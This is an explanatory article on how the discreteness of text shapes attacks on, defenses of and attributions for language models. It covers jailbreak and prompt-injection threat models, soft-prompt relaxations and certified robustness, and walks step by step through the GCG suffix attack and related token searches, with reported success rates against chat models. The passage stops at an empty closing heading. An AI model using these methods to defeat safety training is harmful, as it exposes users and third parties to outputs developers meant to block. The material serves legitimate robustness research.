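# How the discreteness of text shapes attacks, defenses and audits of language models

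## What is different about attacking a model that reads text?

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes the probability that each unit of text in its vocabulary comes next. Chatbots and AI agents run on such models, and their developers train them to refuse certain requests. An adversarial attack is an input designed to defeat that training or to misdirect the model in some other way. Researchers first studied such attacks mainly on programs that classify images, where tiny changes to the pixels can change the label. Text limits an attacker more, because they can replace one word with another but cannot move a word by a small amount. The arithmetic inside the model is still smooth, and much of the research on attacking and defending language models takes place in that smooth space. Determining whether its results apply to actual text requires a few definitions and one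 short piece of mathematics.

### From a string to a probability

Before a language model reads the string "The penguin swims", a separate program, the tokenizer, cuts it into tokens, which are units from a fixed list called the vocabulary. Most language models use byte-pair encoding, which starts with single characters and repeatedly joins the pair of neighbouring tokens that occurs most often in a body of training text, adding each joined pair to the vocabulary as a new token. To cut a new string, the tokenizer applies the same merges in the same order. The tokenizer of Llama 3, an open model from Meta, cuts "penguin" into "p" and "enguin" (Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck, 2025, *Adversarial Tokenization*). Suppose the whole sentence becomes four tokens, leaving spaces aside: "The", "p", "enguin" and "swims".

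Each token has an embedding, a vector of numbers that the model learned in training. If the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens and each embedding has 4,096 numbers, the embeddings form a table E with 32,000 rows and 4,096 columns. Looking up a token's embedding is the same as computing the product xE, where x is a one-hot vector with 32,000 entries, a 1 at the chosen token and 0 everywhere else. Writing the lookup as a product is useful below because x can also be a vector that isn't one-hot.

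The four embeddings then pass through the model's layers. Each layer computes a new vector, called a hidden state, for each position. The model uses the last hidden state to compute the probability that each of the 32,000 tokens comes next. The surrounding software picks a token, appends it and runs the model again.

An attacker usually has a particular continuation in mind. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, expressed that goal as a loss, a number that the attack tries to lower. For a prompt x and a target made of the tokens y₁ to y_H, it is

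L(x) = −log [ p(y₁ | x) · p(y₂ | x, y₁) · … · p(y_H | x, y₁, …, y_{H−1}) ]

The token-forcing loss is the negative natural log of the probability the model gives to a target text. Say the target is "Sure, here is", and the model gives its three words (one token each, for simplicity) probabilities of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. The product is 0.04 and the loss is 3.2. A prompt that raises the first probability to 0.9 raises the product to 0.36 and lowers the loss to 1.0. Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of the answer, an affirmative phrase that repeats the request, because a model that starts by agreeing tends to go on to comply. They targeted the whole phrase rather than just "Sure" because a suffix such as "forget the request and tell a joke" would also make "Sure" likely.

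Every step from the embeddings to the loss is differentiable, so anyone with the model's weights can compute the gradient, which gives the rate at which the loss changes as each input number changes. The gradient with respect to a one-hot vector has one entry per vocabulary token, and each entry is a rough first-order estimate of how swapping in that token would change the loss.

### Attackers and how researchers score them

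Carlini, Nasr and colleagues (2023), in *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?*, distinguish two attackers. The first is a malicious user, who attempts a jailbreak, which is an input that makes the model give an answer its developers trained it to refuse. The second is a malicious third party, who uses prompt injection against an honest user by planting instructions in data that the model reads, such as an email, so that the model follows those instructions instead of the user's.

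White-box access means access to a model's weights and gradients. Attackers without it can sometimes build an attack on an open model and hope that it transfers, meaning that it also works on another model. Researchers report an attack success rate (ASR), the share of attempts or test cases in which the attack achieves its goal. This rate is only as reliable as the test for success. Carlini and colleagues counted any output containing a chosen toxic phrase as a success, including a reply from Vicuna, an open chatbot, that opened with an insult and then called it a joke.

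### Pixels and words

A digital image is a grid of brightness values, usually whole numbers from 0 to 255. An attacker can change every value by a few steps at once, often without a person noticing. These values are discrete too, but the steps are so fine that gradient methods work almost as if the values were continuous. Wang, Wang and Yang (2021), in their survey *Measure and Improve Robustness in NLP Models*, list the discrete search space as the most obvious difference between vision and text, and add that a change to text is nearly always visible.

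The smallest change to a text is swapping one token for another. A prompt of 20 tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000 can take 32,000²⁰ forms, or about 10⁹⁰. Around 640,000 of those differ from a given prompt in exactly one token, and no prompt lies between them and the original. If each token is instead represented by an embedding of 4,096 numbers, the same 20 positions give an attacker 81,920 numbers to adjust. Although these numbers have infinitely many settings, searching them is easier because the gradient gives a direction that lowers the attacker's loss for all of them at once, and a small step in that direction is allowed.

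The early evidence fits this picture. Carlini and colleagues attacked several open models that accept both images and text, and by adjusting the image they made the models produce the targeted toxic output every time. The two text attacks they tried on Vicuna, in which the attacker controlled 30 tokens, succeeded in at most 8% of cases. *Visual Adversarial Examples Jailbreak Aligned Large Language Models* (2023) makes a closer comparison, using a text attack of 32 tokens, as many as the image occupied. The text search used 12 times as much computation and still ended at a higher loss than the image search, even when the image search could change each pixel by at most 16 steps out of 255. The paper notes that no theorem supports this result and that better discrete search might narrow the gap.

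The models that Carlini and colleagues attacked convert images into vectors and feed them to a language model in place of token embeddings. The image attacks therefore steered the language model with vectors that no text produces.

### Four nested sets of inputs

We can list what an attacker might be able to put in a fixed number of positions, from the narrowest case to the widest.

A person typing into a chat window sends characters, which the tokenizer splits into tokens. That person can therefore give the model only the token sequences that the tokenizer produces, called canonical tokenizations.

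**Arbitrary token sequences.** The same string can usually be split into tokens in other ways. "Penguin" can also be "peng" and "uin", and the number of possible splits grows exponentially with the length of the string. In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and Ahia (2025) found that models tuned to follow instructions kept up to 93.4% of their performance across 20 benchmarks when the text was split in randomly chosen, unusual ways. Their refusals are less robust. Geh and colleagues kept the text of harmful requests unchanged and searched for splits that would make a model comply. On one set of requests, Llama 3's average score rose from 0.023 to 0.275, on a scale from 0 (refusal or useless answer) to 1 (full answer). The distinction between strings and token sequences therefore matters for safety, but only when attackers can submit tokens directly. Searching over token sequences is generally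 called text-trigger optimization, which *TROPT* (2026), an open framework for such searches, defines as finding a discrete token sequence that optimizes some objective.

**Weighted mixtures of tokens.** Here the vector x may hold any non-negative weights that sum to 1, so xE is a weighted average of embeddings, such as 70% "swims" and 30% "flies". A mixture matches a real token only when one of its weights is 1. *Reward Under Attack* (2026) describes a search over these mixtures to attack models that grade the steps of a chain of reasoning. The search gradually pushes each mixture towards a single token.

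**Arbitrary embeddings.** The attacker can set all 81,920 numbers to any values, including ones far from any token or mixture of tokens. A sequence of vectors optimized this way is called a soft prompt, while a hard prompt is made of real tokens. *Soft Prompt Threats* (2024) formalizes these attacks with no limit on how far the vectors may move.

Each set contains the one before it. A relaxation replaces the choice among tokens with a search over one of the two continuous sets, and rounding turns the solution back into tokens.

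### The containment rule

Fix a model, a target and everything in the prompt that the attacker cannot touch. For a set of inputs S, let m(S) be the lowest loss that any input in S can reach (or approach, if S is infinite). If S lies inside a larger set T, every input in S is also available in T, and therefore

m(T) ≤ m(S).

Enlarging the set can only help the attacker. Suppose an attack succeeds when the loss falls below a threshold τ. If m(T) is at least τ, then so is m(S), so safety over the larger set implies safety over text. If m(T) is below τ, m(S) may or may not be, because the input that broke the model may be one that no text produces. For example, suppose the input is a single number, the only two tokens are at 0 and 1, and the loss is 4 at both tokens and 0.1 halfway between them. For any τ between 0.1 and 4, the relaxed attack can succeed but no text attack can.

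The argument holds for any fixed test of the model's behaviour, not just the token-forcing loss, as long as the test is the same for both sets.

Some researchers have proved that models are robust by overestimating what an attacker can do. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) presents a method that considers all permitted word swaps in a sentence at once and computes, layer by layer, an interval containing every value the network could produce. The final interval contains every loss that real swaps can cause, so if its worst value is harmless, every swap is harmless. *Achieving Verified Robustness to Symbol Substitutions via Interval Bound Propagation* (2019) starts the same kind of calculation from the set of mixtures. Both papers concern text classifiers, which are much simpler than today's chatbots. For testing without proofs, Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023),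 in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*, advise keeping the constraints on the attacker as loose as possible. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, give Google DeepMind's internal attackers extra advantages because outsiders may try much harder than the company's own testers did.

People also tend to read too much into an embedding attack that fails when converted to text. *One Token Embedding Is Enough to Deadlock Your Large Reasoning Model* (2025) reports an optimized embedding that worked as an attack until each vector was replaced with the nearest real token. The distance to the nearest tokens was often larger than the error the attack could tolerate. This failure rules out one candidate text attack, but it does not prove that no text attack exists.

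### Two ways the safe direction fails

The rule is about the lowest loss in the larger set, but an optimizer gives only the lowest loss it found, and the true minimum may be lower. A successful search shows that the larger set contains an attack, since the attacking input can be inspected. A failed search doesn't show that the set contains none, because it may have failed only because the optimizer was weak.

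Carlini and colleagues measured how weak the text attacks were. They used brute force to build test cases for GPT-2, an older model, in which they knew that some prompt would produce the required output. The better of two leading text attacks solved 11.1% of the cases and the other solved 3.1%. When allowed ten times as many tokens, they still solved only 30.6% and 9.5%. The low success rates on Vicuna were therefore poor evidence that Vicuna was robust, and Carlini and colleagues conjectured that a better text attack would break such models. Later in 2023, Zou and colleagues produced one that elicited 99 of 100 harmful behaviours from Vicuna.

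Continuous searches can miss things too. *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a small perturbation could change which token an attention head (a component that weighs the other positions in the text) weights most heavily. It compared a mix of random sampling and gradient search with an exact check, on a network with only eight input numbers. In one of 24 cases, the search found the head stable but the exact check did not. That is a good record, but a 20-token soft prompt has some ten thousand times as many numbers, so a search over one could miss more.

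The second failure occurs, whatever the optimizer, when the larger set does not contain the text attack. Many defenders and verifiers choose such a set by allowing each embedding to move only within a small ball around its original value. Zhang and colleagues used a radius of 0.001 for BERT-tiny, a small model with 30,522 tokens. The two closest token embeddings in that model are 0.030 apart, measured by the largest difference in any one coordinate. That is thirty times the radius, so the ball around a token's embedding contains no other token embedding. A proof that the model behaves well throughout the ball therefore covers only one prompt, the original. Zhang and colleagues state that their guarantee concerns continuous perturbations, not word swaps.

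Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, call the underlying problem the embedding gap. Every point near an image is also an image, but few points near an embedded sentence correspond to any sentence. Their classifiers represent a whole sentence as one vector, and they point out that a verifier could certify 100% of its regions even if none of them contained a new sentence. Larger regions are more likely to contain new sentences but are harder to verify.

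Text attacks that add tokens also fall outside the ball of embedding perturbations. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux, Günnemann and colleagues, 2024) defines both a ball around each of the prompt's n embeddings and the set of inputs in which the prompt is followed by m tokens of the attacker's choice. An input with n + m positions is not in any ball around n positions, whatever the radius. Yet the models trained against perturbations in the ball resisted text attacks better, including attacks that append a suffix. This improvement cannot be explained by the ball containing the text attacks, and *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) investigates why such training helps.

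Testing a model on all embeddings would avoid the problem, because they include every text attack of the same length. But models almost always fail this test. Schwinn and colleagues got a Llama 2 chat model to produce the target response in every case, after an average of 8.8 passes through the model. A useful set of inputs has to contain the text attacks but be small enough that a model has some chance of passing the test.

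*Towards Robustness Against Natural Language Word Substitutions* (Dong, Ji and colleagues, 2021) proposes defending against word swaps by training on mixtures of a word and its permitted substitutes. These mixtures form the smallest convex set that contains the word and all its substitutes. In tests on film reviews with an LSTM, an older type of network, accuracy under one text attack was 1.0% without any defense, 20.1% after training on a ball, 64.7% with a box drawn around the substitutes, and 79.0% with mixtures. Part of that gain comes from a penalty on mixtures that spread their weight over several words. When Dong and colleagues removed the penalty in a separate comparison, accuracy under a second attack fell from 75.7% to 61.6%.

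## How well do gradients predict the effect of changing a word?

A gradient is most reliable for very small changes to the input. Swapping one word for another moves the input far in embedding space, and the gradient may change along the way. Attackers who search over tokens still rely on gradients because testing every swap exactly would take too much computation. Researchers also rely on gradients to explain which words a model's output depended on.

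### One backward pass for every swap

Take one position in the prompt and hold everything else fixed. Let u be the embedding of the current token, v the embedding of a possible replacement, and g the gradient of the loss L at u. A first-order Taylor expansion extends the loss from u in a straight line:

L(v) ≈ L(u) + (v − u) · g

The estimated change in loss is therefore (v − u) · g. Since u · g is the same for every replacement at this position, we can rank the replacements by v · g alone. Multiplying the embedding table E by g computes v · g for all 32,000 tokens at once, and the product is the one-hot gradient.

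A 20-token prompt has about 640,000 possible single-token swaps. Computing their exact losses takes a forward pass for each swap, while estimating them all from the gradient takes one forward pass and one backward pass in total.

*HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) introduced this estimate to attack text classifiers, mainly ones that read single characters. The attack looks for the flip with the largest estimated increase in the classifier's loss. It compares flips at different positions, where u · g differs, so it must subtract the current character's entry from the new one's. To combine several flips, it keeps the ten most promising edited texts and computes a new gradient after each change.

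This attack fooled the classifier on more than 90% of a set of news articles, even when success required 90% confidence in the wrong label. When the threshold was 50%, the attack changed an average of 4.18% of the characters. In one story about Soweto, replacing the last letter of "mood" with a "P" changed the label from world news to science and technology.

Swapping words was harder. Ebrahimi and colleagues wanted to preserve the meaning of film reviews, so they allowed swaps only between words with similar embeddings and the same part of speech, and left very common words alone. One or two swaps changed the classifier's label on only 41 reviews, about 2% of those it had labelled correctly. Most of that difficulty comes from the constraints, which don't apply to a jailbreak suffix because it doesn't have to preserve any meaning.

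Ebrahimi and colleagues also trained classifiers on their own flips. This lowered the attack's success rate from 98.2% to 69.3%, while training on noise added to the character embeddings left it at 87.4%. The comparison somewhat favours the flips, because the test attack used the same kind of flip.

### A swap that looks good and is bad

Suppose an embedding is a single number x, the loss is −x + 2x², and the current token is at x = 0, where the slope is −1. The attacker wants to lower the loss and can choose between two replacement tokens.

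| Replacement | Estimated change | True change |
|---|---|---|
| x = 1 | −1 | +1 |
| x = 0.2 | −0.2 | −0.12 |

Ranking by the estimate puts the far candidate first, even though that swap raises the loss. The loss falls only until x = 0.25, and by x = 1 it is well above where it started. The estimate leaves out the term 2x², which is 0.08 for the near candidate and 2 for the far one, so the error is twenty-five times as large at five times the distance. With real embeddings, the first missing term is ½(v − u)ᵀH(v − u), where H is the matrix of second derivatives. This term also grows with the square of the distance in any given direction.

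Most measurements of the gradient estimate's accuracy concern greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), the attack Zou and colleagues used to break Vicuna. GCG uses the estimate to shortlist token swaps, then computes the true loss for a sample of them. Li, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Faster-GCG*, compared the estimated and true rankings of the shortlisted tokens over 640 samples. The concordance correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 for none, was 0.044.

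That number is strong evidence that the gradient ranks tokens poorly within the shortlist. But it covers only tokens that the gradient had already placed near the top, so it is weaker evidence about whether the shortlist is better than the rest of the vocabulary.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2026) searched for prompts that strongly activate a chosen feature inside Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google, rather than prompts that produce a target text. For 50 features, they replayed earlier searches and recorded which new token swaps improved the prompt. Among the 1,024 tokens with the best gradients, a token near the top of the ranking was barely more likely to help than one further down, but the largest improvements were concentrated near the top. When they drew tokens from the whole vocabulary, the better-ranked part contained more improvements.

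The gradient estimate also systematically missed good swaps. When Cardoso and colleagues took candidates from the tokens the model predicted as likely, some that helped had very poor gradient ranks. Most of these were punctuation and formatting tokens.

### Repairing the ranking

The worked example suggests one fix, which is to penalise distance. Li, Li and colleagues do this by ranking tokens by v · g + λ‖v − u‖, where a larger λ favours nearer tokens. With λ = 2, the two candidates above score +1 and +0.2, and the nearer one now comes first. On real models, with λ = 10, the penalty raised the agreement from 0.044 to 0.285, although most of the ordering is still wrong.

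*TAO-Attack* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2026) identifies a different problem, in the dot product itself. The predicted decrease, −g · (v − u), equals the length of the gradient times the length of the step times the cosine of the angle between the step and the downhill direction. A token can therefore rank highly either because it lies in the right direction or because it is far away. For example, if the downhill direction −g is (1, 0), a step of (1, 0) follows it exactly and has a predicted decrease of 1. A step of (2, 3) has a predicted decrease of 2, so it ranks higher, even though most of its movement is sideways, where the gradient gives no reason to expect an improvement.

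TAO-Attack first ranks candidate tokens by the cosine, keeps the best-aligned ones, and then samples from those, favouring tokens with larger predicted decreases in the loss. In a comparison that changed only this step, the success rate rose from 55% to 65% and the average number of iterations fell from 687 to 620. Replacing the attack's loss and target text helped much more, bringing success to 100% after an average of 261 iterations.

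A swap in the right direction can still be harmful if the step is too long. In the one-dimensional example, both candidates lie exactly downhill, so both have a cosine of 1. At its usual sampling temperature of 0.5, TAO-Attack would draw the harmful swap about 83% of the time. It can tell the two apart only by the true loss, which it computes for the candidates it samples. More generally, Xu and colleagues' bound on the loss after a swap includes a penalty that grows with the square of the step's length.

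A third repair changes the gradient. In a language model, each block adds its output to its input, so a change at the input reaches the loss both through the block's computation and through the connection that skips it. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Improved Generation of Adversarial Examples Against Safety-aligned LLMs*, found that in most blocks of Llama 2 7B Chat the gradients along the two routes pointed in partly opposite directions. When they halved the part that runs through the blocks' computations, the share of attacks that produced the exact target text rose from 54% to 72%. The distorted gradient was a better guide to swaps than the exact one, even though the exact gradient is by definition correct for tiny movements.

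### When the true loss makes the final choice

A poor ranking matters less if the attacker can check many candidates. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, tested how much the gradient contributes in that case. They wanted to know why GCG fails against SecAlign, a method of training models to ignore instructions planted in data. On 50 test prompts, they ran two searches from the same random starting tokens, each with 20 adjustable tokens, 500 steps and 512 candidates per step. One search drew its candidates from the tokens with the best gradients, the other at random. Both then kept the candidate with the lowest true loss.

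The two searches did about equally well. In the comparison that averaged over the most runs, the gradient-guided search ended with a loss 0.2 lower on average, with a standard deviation of 2.5 across the 50 prompts. The true advantage could therefore be as large as about 0.9, so the experiment rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. The target was also a single short word, and the results may differ for other targets.

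The gradient may help more when the attacker checks fewer candidates. Li, Guo and colleagues reduced GCG's candidates from 512 to 20 per step and drew them from only the four best-ranked tokens at each position. The share of exact matches on Llama 2 7B Chat fell only from 60% to 54%, while the time per attack dropped from 85 minutes to 3. They did not test a random search with 20 candidates, so the comparison doesn't show how much the gradient contributed to that success. The result is consistent with the finding in *ADAPT* that the rare large improvements cluster at the top ranks.

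In *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2026) trained a linear function to predict the gradient from a hidden state, which removes the backward pass. They then used the predicted gradients to propose swaps for GCG. On harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, success rates were similar with predicted and exact gradients, at 50.9% and 49.4% on Qwen2.5-3B, and 19.4% and 17.2% on Llama 2 7B.

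Replacing exact gradients with predicted ones reduced the success of attacks on embeddings far more than that of token attacks, because in embedding attacks the gradient alone determines how the input moves. On Qwen2.5-3B, an embedding attack that took ten gradient steps succeeded in 72.1% of cases with exact gradients and 18.7% with predicted ones. Token attacks tolerate inaccurate gradients because they check each proposed change exactly, a step missing from explanation methods that report the gradient's estimate directly.

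### The same estimate as an explanation

An attribution method scores each word's contribution to some output F, such as the probability of a label. One of the simplest is gradient-times-input, which multiplies each number in a word's embedding e by the matching entry of the gradient of F and adds the products, giving e · ∇F(e). This score is the first-order estimate of how much F would fall if the embedding were replaced with a vector of zeros.

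If F(x) = −x + 2x² again, but the word is now at x = 1, the slope there is 3, so the score is 3. But the true difference between F(1) and F(0) is 1.

A vector of zeros isn't normally a token's embedding, and the model may never have received one in training. In *Unlocking Token Rewards via Training-Free Reward Attribution*, Wu, Tan and colleagues (2026) therefore compare each token with a real one, the padding token, which is otherwise used to fill unused positions. They start from a reward model that grades the steps of a chain of reasoning, and try to find which tokens in a step contributed to its grade. A token's score is the gradient of the grade with respect to the token's embedding, times the difference between that embedding and the padding token's. The padding token almost never occurs inside a reasoning text, and its embedding is familiar to the model, although in Qwen models the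 same token also marks the ends of documents.

Wu and colleagues used the scores to train models on mathematics. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached 40.3% on the 2024 problems of AIME, a difficult school competition, compared with 28.8% when the only reward was for correct final answers. The model trained with the scores also received the step grades themselves, so the gain doesn't isolate the value of the token scores. The scores' signs may be of limited use, since a version that rewarded tokens with positive scores and penalized those with negative ones did worse than one that used only their size. Wu and colleagues suggest that the positive and negative amounts within a step were out of balance, and caution that the estimates can be noisy.

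### Integrated gradients and the path between words

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a way to deal with a slope that changes along the way. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline input b that is meant to carry no information and moves in a straight line to the actual input e, averaging the gradient over the whole route. The score for coordinate j is

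IGⱼ = (eⱼ − bⱼ) ∫₀¹ ∂F/∂eⱼ (b + t(e − b)) dt

In practice, programs approximate the integral with an average over a few dozen to a few hundred points. The scores add up to F(e) − F(b), the full difference between the two outputs. This property is called completeness. In the one-number example, the average slope between 0 and 1 is 1, so the score is 1, which is correct.

A word's score depends on the baseline. Moving the baseline from x = 0 to x = 2, where the output is 6, changes the score from 1 to −5, so the word now seems to lower the output. Both scores are correct, but they compare the word with different baselines. A black picture is a common baseline for images. For text, people have used zeros, padding tokens and mask tokens, but none of these obviously represents the absence of a word.

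When a sentence has several words, there is also the problem of how to divide the total among them. Suppose the output is xy, where x and y are numbers representing two words that matter only in combination. Both numbers are 1 and both baselines are 0. Gradient-times-input gives each word a score of 1, so the scores add up to 2, although the total difference in output is only 1. Integrated gradients gives each word ½. Removing either word lowers the output by 1, which agrees with gradient-times-input but not with integrated gradients.

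Integrated gradients divides the total equally here because both words move from the baseline together. If the first word moved all the way before the second started, the first would get 0 and the second 1. Both routes satisfy completeness, so completeness can't show which division is right.

For text, the straight route also passes through inputs that match no real sequence of tokens. If the baseline is a real token, the halfway point is a sequence of mixtures, such as 50% "swims" and 50% padding. If the baseline is all zeros, the points may not be mixtures of tokens. The model's behaviour at these points can change how the total is divided among the words, but not the total itself, which depends only on the two ends.

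*Discretized Integrated Gradients for Explaining Language Models* (Sanyal and Ren, 2021) replaces the straight line used in ordinary integrated gradients with a path that stays close to real words. The method picks each intermediate word from the neighbours of the current one, then adjusts its embedding so that every coordinate moves steadily towards the baseline. The adjusted points are no longer exactly tokens, but they lie nearer to tokens than points on the straight line do. On several sentiment-labelled review datasets, the method did better overall than ordinary integrated gradients, both in automatic tests that remove words and in human ratings.

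Enguehard (2023), in *Sequential Integrated Gradients*, objects that moving all the words at once can produce a sentence whose meaning has little to do with the original. His method moves one word at a time and keeps the rest of the sentence intact. Its baseline is the mask token, which appears throughout the training of models such as BERT. He reports better results than earlier path methods on similar sentiment tests.

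By completeness, the scores for one word's coordinates add up to the difference between the output for the original sentence and the output with that word masked. Two forward passes would give the same number without gradients or intermediate points. At the level of whole words, then, the method largely measures the effect of masking a word, so it's not surprising that it does well in tests that remove words. Applying it to today's chatbots takes some care, because most of them weren't trained with a mask token.

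### Patching hidden states

Researchers who study models' inner workings ask a similar question about hidden states. In activation patching, they run the model on two prompts, copy one hidden state from the second run into the first, and measure how the output changes. Each hidden state they test requires another forward pass, and a large model processing a long prompt has many hidden states.

Attribution patching, which Neel Nanda described in 2023, replaces those runs with the first-order estimate. If h is the original hidden state and h′ is the one to be copied in, the estimated effect is (h′ − h) · ∇F(h), which is HotFlip's formula with hidden states in place of embeddings. Computing this estimate for every hidden state in the model takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

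*DataDignity* (2026) uses the same idea to look for the training documents behind an answer. It represents each document as a vector and estimates how much the log-probability of the answer would rise if the hidden states moved a fraction α of the way towards that vector. Once the document vectors are stored, ranking them all takes one matrix multiplication. The estimate's error is of order α², so the ranking is reliable only if α is small. Researchers can choose a small α for this method, but swapping a token always means taking the full step.

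Gradients can still accurately predict the effect of replacing a whole hidden state. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) compared the gradient estimate with the true effect and found a median error between 0.05% and 3.8% for each model in the main comparison. The errors also behaved like those of a smooth curve. On test sets built to check this, taking the gradient at the midpoint of the step instead of its start changed the sign of the error in 880 of 882 cases, as the paper's theory predicts. The main exception was Gemma 2 9B, which passes its final scores through a function that flattens out at large values. The estimate was less accurate there.

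These errors are tiny, while the rankings for token swaps are close to random. The two results come from different tasks and measures, so they can't be compared directly, but depth in the network probably explains part of the gap. Li, Guo and colleagues randomly changed tokens in adversarial prompts for Llama 2 7B Chat and checked how well a linear estimate at each layer tracked the resulting loss. The correlation exceeded 0.8 after the fourteenth layer. A change at the input has to pass through every layer, and each one can make the response less linear.

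Even at inner layers, gradient estimates that are accurate on average can be badly wrong in particular cases. *AtP\** (Kramár, Lieberum, Shah and Nanda, 2024) studies cases where attribution patching assigns almost no effect to a component that has a large one. One cause is the softmax function, which turns an attention head's scores into weights that sum to 1. Suppose a head gives two positions scores of 10 and 0, so that the first gets a weight of 0.99995. The softmax curve is almost flat there, so if a patch lowers the first score from 10 to −10, the gradient estimate predicts that the weight will fall by about 0.0009. The weight actually falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0.

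AtP\* fixes this by computing the new attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the later steps. The second cause is cancellation. A component may raise the output directly and lower it through later layers by almost the same amount, and a small error in either part can then hide a real effect. AtP\* repeats the backward pass several times, blocking the gradient through a different layer each time so that the effects don't cancel in every pass, and averages the absolute values of the results. Both fixes require extra computation, though far less than patching every component, and Kramár and colleagues recommend checking the highest-ranked components with real patches.

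### Testing explanations by removing words

The obvious way to test an explanation is to change the words it ranks highest. *ERASER* (DeYoung et al., 2020) made two versions of this test standard. Comprehensiveness is how much the predicted label's probability falls when those words are removed, which should be a lot if the explanation is good. Sufficiency is how much it falls when only those words are kept, which should be little. If a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.9, and removing the two highest-scoring words reduces it to 0.3, the comprehensiveness is 0.6. Removing two random words from the same sentence gives a baseline.

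Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, argue that such tests can mislead. A sentence with its key words removed is unlike anything the model was trained on, so the model's output may reflect accidents such as its random initial weights rather than the information the missing words carried. Two models that treat ordinary sentences identically could then receive different explanations. The objection also applies to path methods, since they rely on inputs even less like the training data.

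Hase and colleagues propose including sentences with missing words in the model's training, so that they are no longer unusual. This works for someone who is already training a classifier, but it is much less practical for an existing large chatbot, and the explanation would then describe the retrained model instead of the original. They also compared five ways of removing words and found that some produce more unusual inputs than others. Another option is to replace a word with a plausible alternative, which keeps the sentence ordinary but measures the difference between two words instead of the contribution of one.

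Even with these precautions, gradient explanations did not do especially well. Across six text classification datasets, Hase and colleagues compared integrated gradients and several other methods with a random search, which tries many sets of words and keeps the one that scores best on the test. Only their own local search, which also checks the true effect of each set it tries, consistently beat random search. Pandya and colleagues' random attack search was competitive with gradients because it too computed the real result before choosing.

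Unusual inputs are less of a problem for attacks than for explanations. An explanation should describe how a model handles ordinary text, so strange behaviour on a garbled sentence is a distraction. But an attacker can send the model that garbled sentence, and the strange behaviour may be what the attacker needs.

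## How do attacks search directly over tokens?

An attacker who wants a working text prompt can search over tokens from the start. Most such searches propose changes to the current prompt, compute the true loss for each and keep the best. They differ mainly in where the proposals come from and how much access to the model they need.

### From universal triggers to GCG

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) extended HotFlip to search for a universal trigger, a short sequence of tokens that causes the same error when placed in front of any input from a dataset. The search starts with a filler such as "the the the" and uses the gradient, averaged over a batch of texts, to shortlist replacements for each position. It then works through the positions from left to right, keeping the few versions with the lowest true loss. Three words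 found this way lowered a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive film reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%.

*AUTOPROMPT* (Shin, Razeghi and colleagues, 2020) used a similar search for a harmless purpose. To test what models had learned before being trained for a particular task, the researchers searched for tokens that would make a model fill in a blank correctly. At each step, the method picks one position, uses gradients to shortlist k replacement tokens, runs the model once with each and keeps the best. With the resulting prompts, RoBERTa classified the sentiment of film reviews with 91.4% accuracy, compared with 85.2% for a prompt written by hand.

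GCG differs from AutoPrompt mainly by considering every position at each step instead of just one. Zou and colleagues gave both methods 20 adjustable tokens, 512 candidates per step and 500 steps, and tried to make models output exact strings. AutoPrompt succeeded on 25% of the strings with Vicuna and 3% with Llama 2 7B Chat, while GCG succeeded on 88% and 57%. GCG likely did better because the best swap is often at a position other than the one AutoPrompt picked.

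### One step of GCG

Suppose the target is "Sure, here is a poem about penguins", the attacker controls a 20-token suffix after the user's request, and the vocabulary has 32,000 tokens. With the usual settings, one step goes as follows.

1. A forward and a backward pass give the gradient of the token-forcing loss for all 640,000 one-hot entries.
2. At each position, GCG shortlists the 256 tokens with the most negative entries. The shortlists contain 5,120 swaps in total.
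3. It draws 512 swaps at random, each time choosing a position and then a token from that position's shortlist.
4. It runs the model on all 512 edited prompts and computes their true losses.
5. It makes the swap with the lowest true loss.

GCG makes whichever of the 512 swaps gives the lowest loss, even if all of them raise it. The loss can therefore go up from one step to the next, as Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) note in *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models*. The shortlists also favour long steps, a flaw that Xu and colleagues tried to correct in TAO-Attack.

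An inaccurate gradient does limited harm because GCG uses it only to choose the shortlist. If 1 in 100 of the shortlisted swaps lowers the loss, a sample of 512 has a 99.4% chance (1 − 0.99⁵¹²) of including at least one of them. If only 1 in 1,000 does, the chance is 40%. The gradient is therefore useful when such swaps are rare and it makes them more common in the shortlist. GCG samples uniformly from the shortlist, so it can work even though the gradient's ranking of the shortlisted tokens barely agrees with their true ranking.

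### What a full run costs

Each step tests 512 of the 640,000 possible swaps, or 0.08%, so a run of 500 steps requires 256,000 loss evaluations. Testing every swap at each step would take 320 million.

Computing the gradient takes comparatively little compute. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) calculates the compute used by a version of GCG with 128 candidates per step. For large models, the total changes by only about 1% in either direction depending on whether a backward pass takes as much compute as two forward passes or four. To use much less compute, an attacker has to test fewer candidates or take fewer steps.

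*Sampling-aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) estimates that one GCG step against Llama 3.1 8B takes 3.3 × 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations. Generating a 256-token response takes 3.8 × 10¹², so one step uses the same amount of computation as 87 responses, and a full run the same as about 43,000. An attacker can therefore sample many responses to a suffix before deciding that it has failed, while adding little to the attack's total computation.

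### When the tokens change on the way to the model

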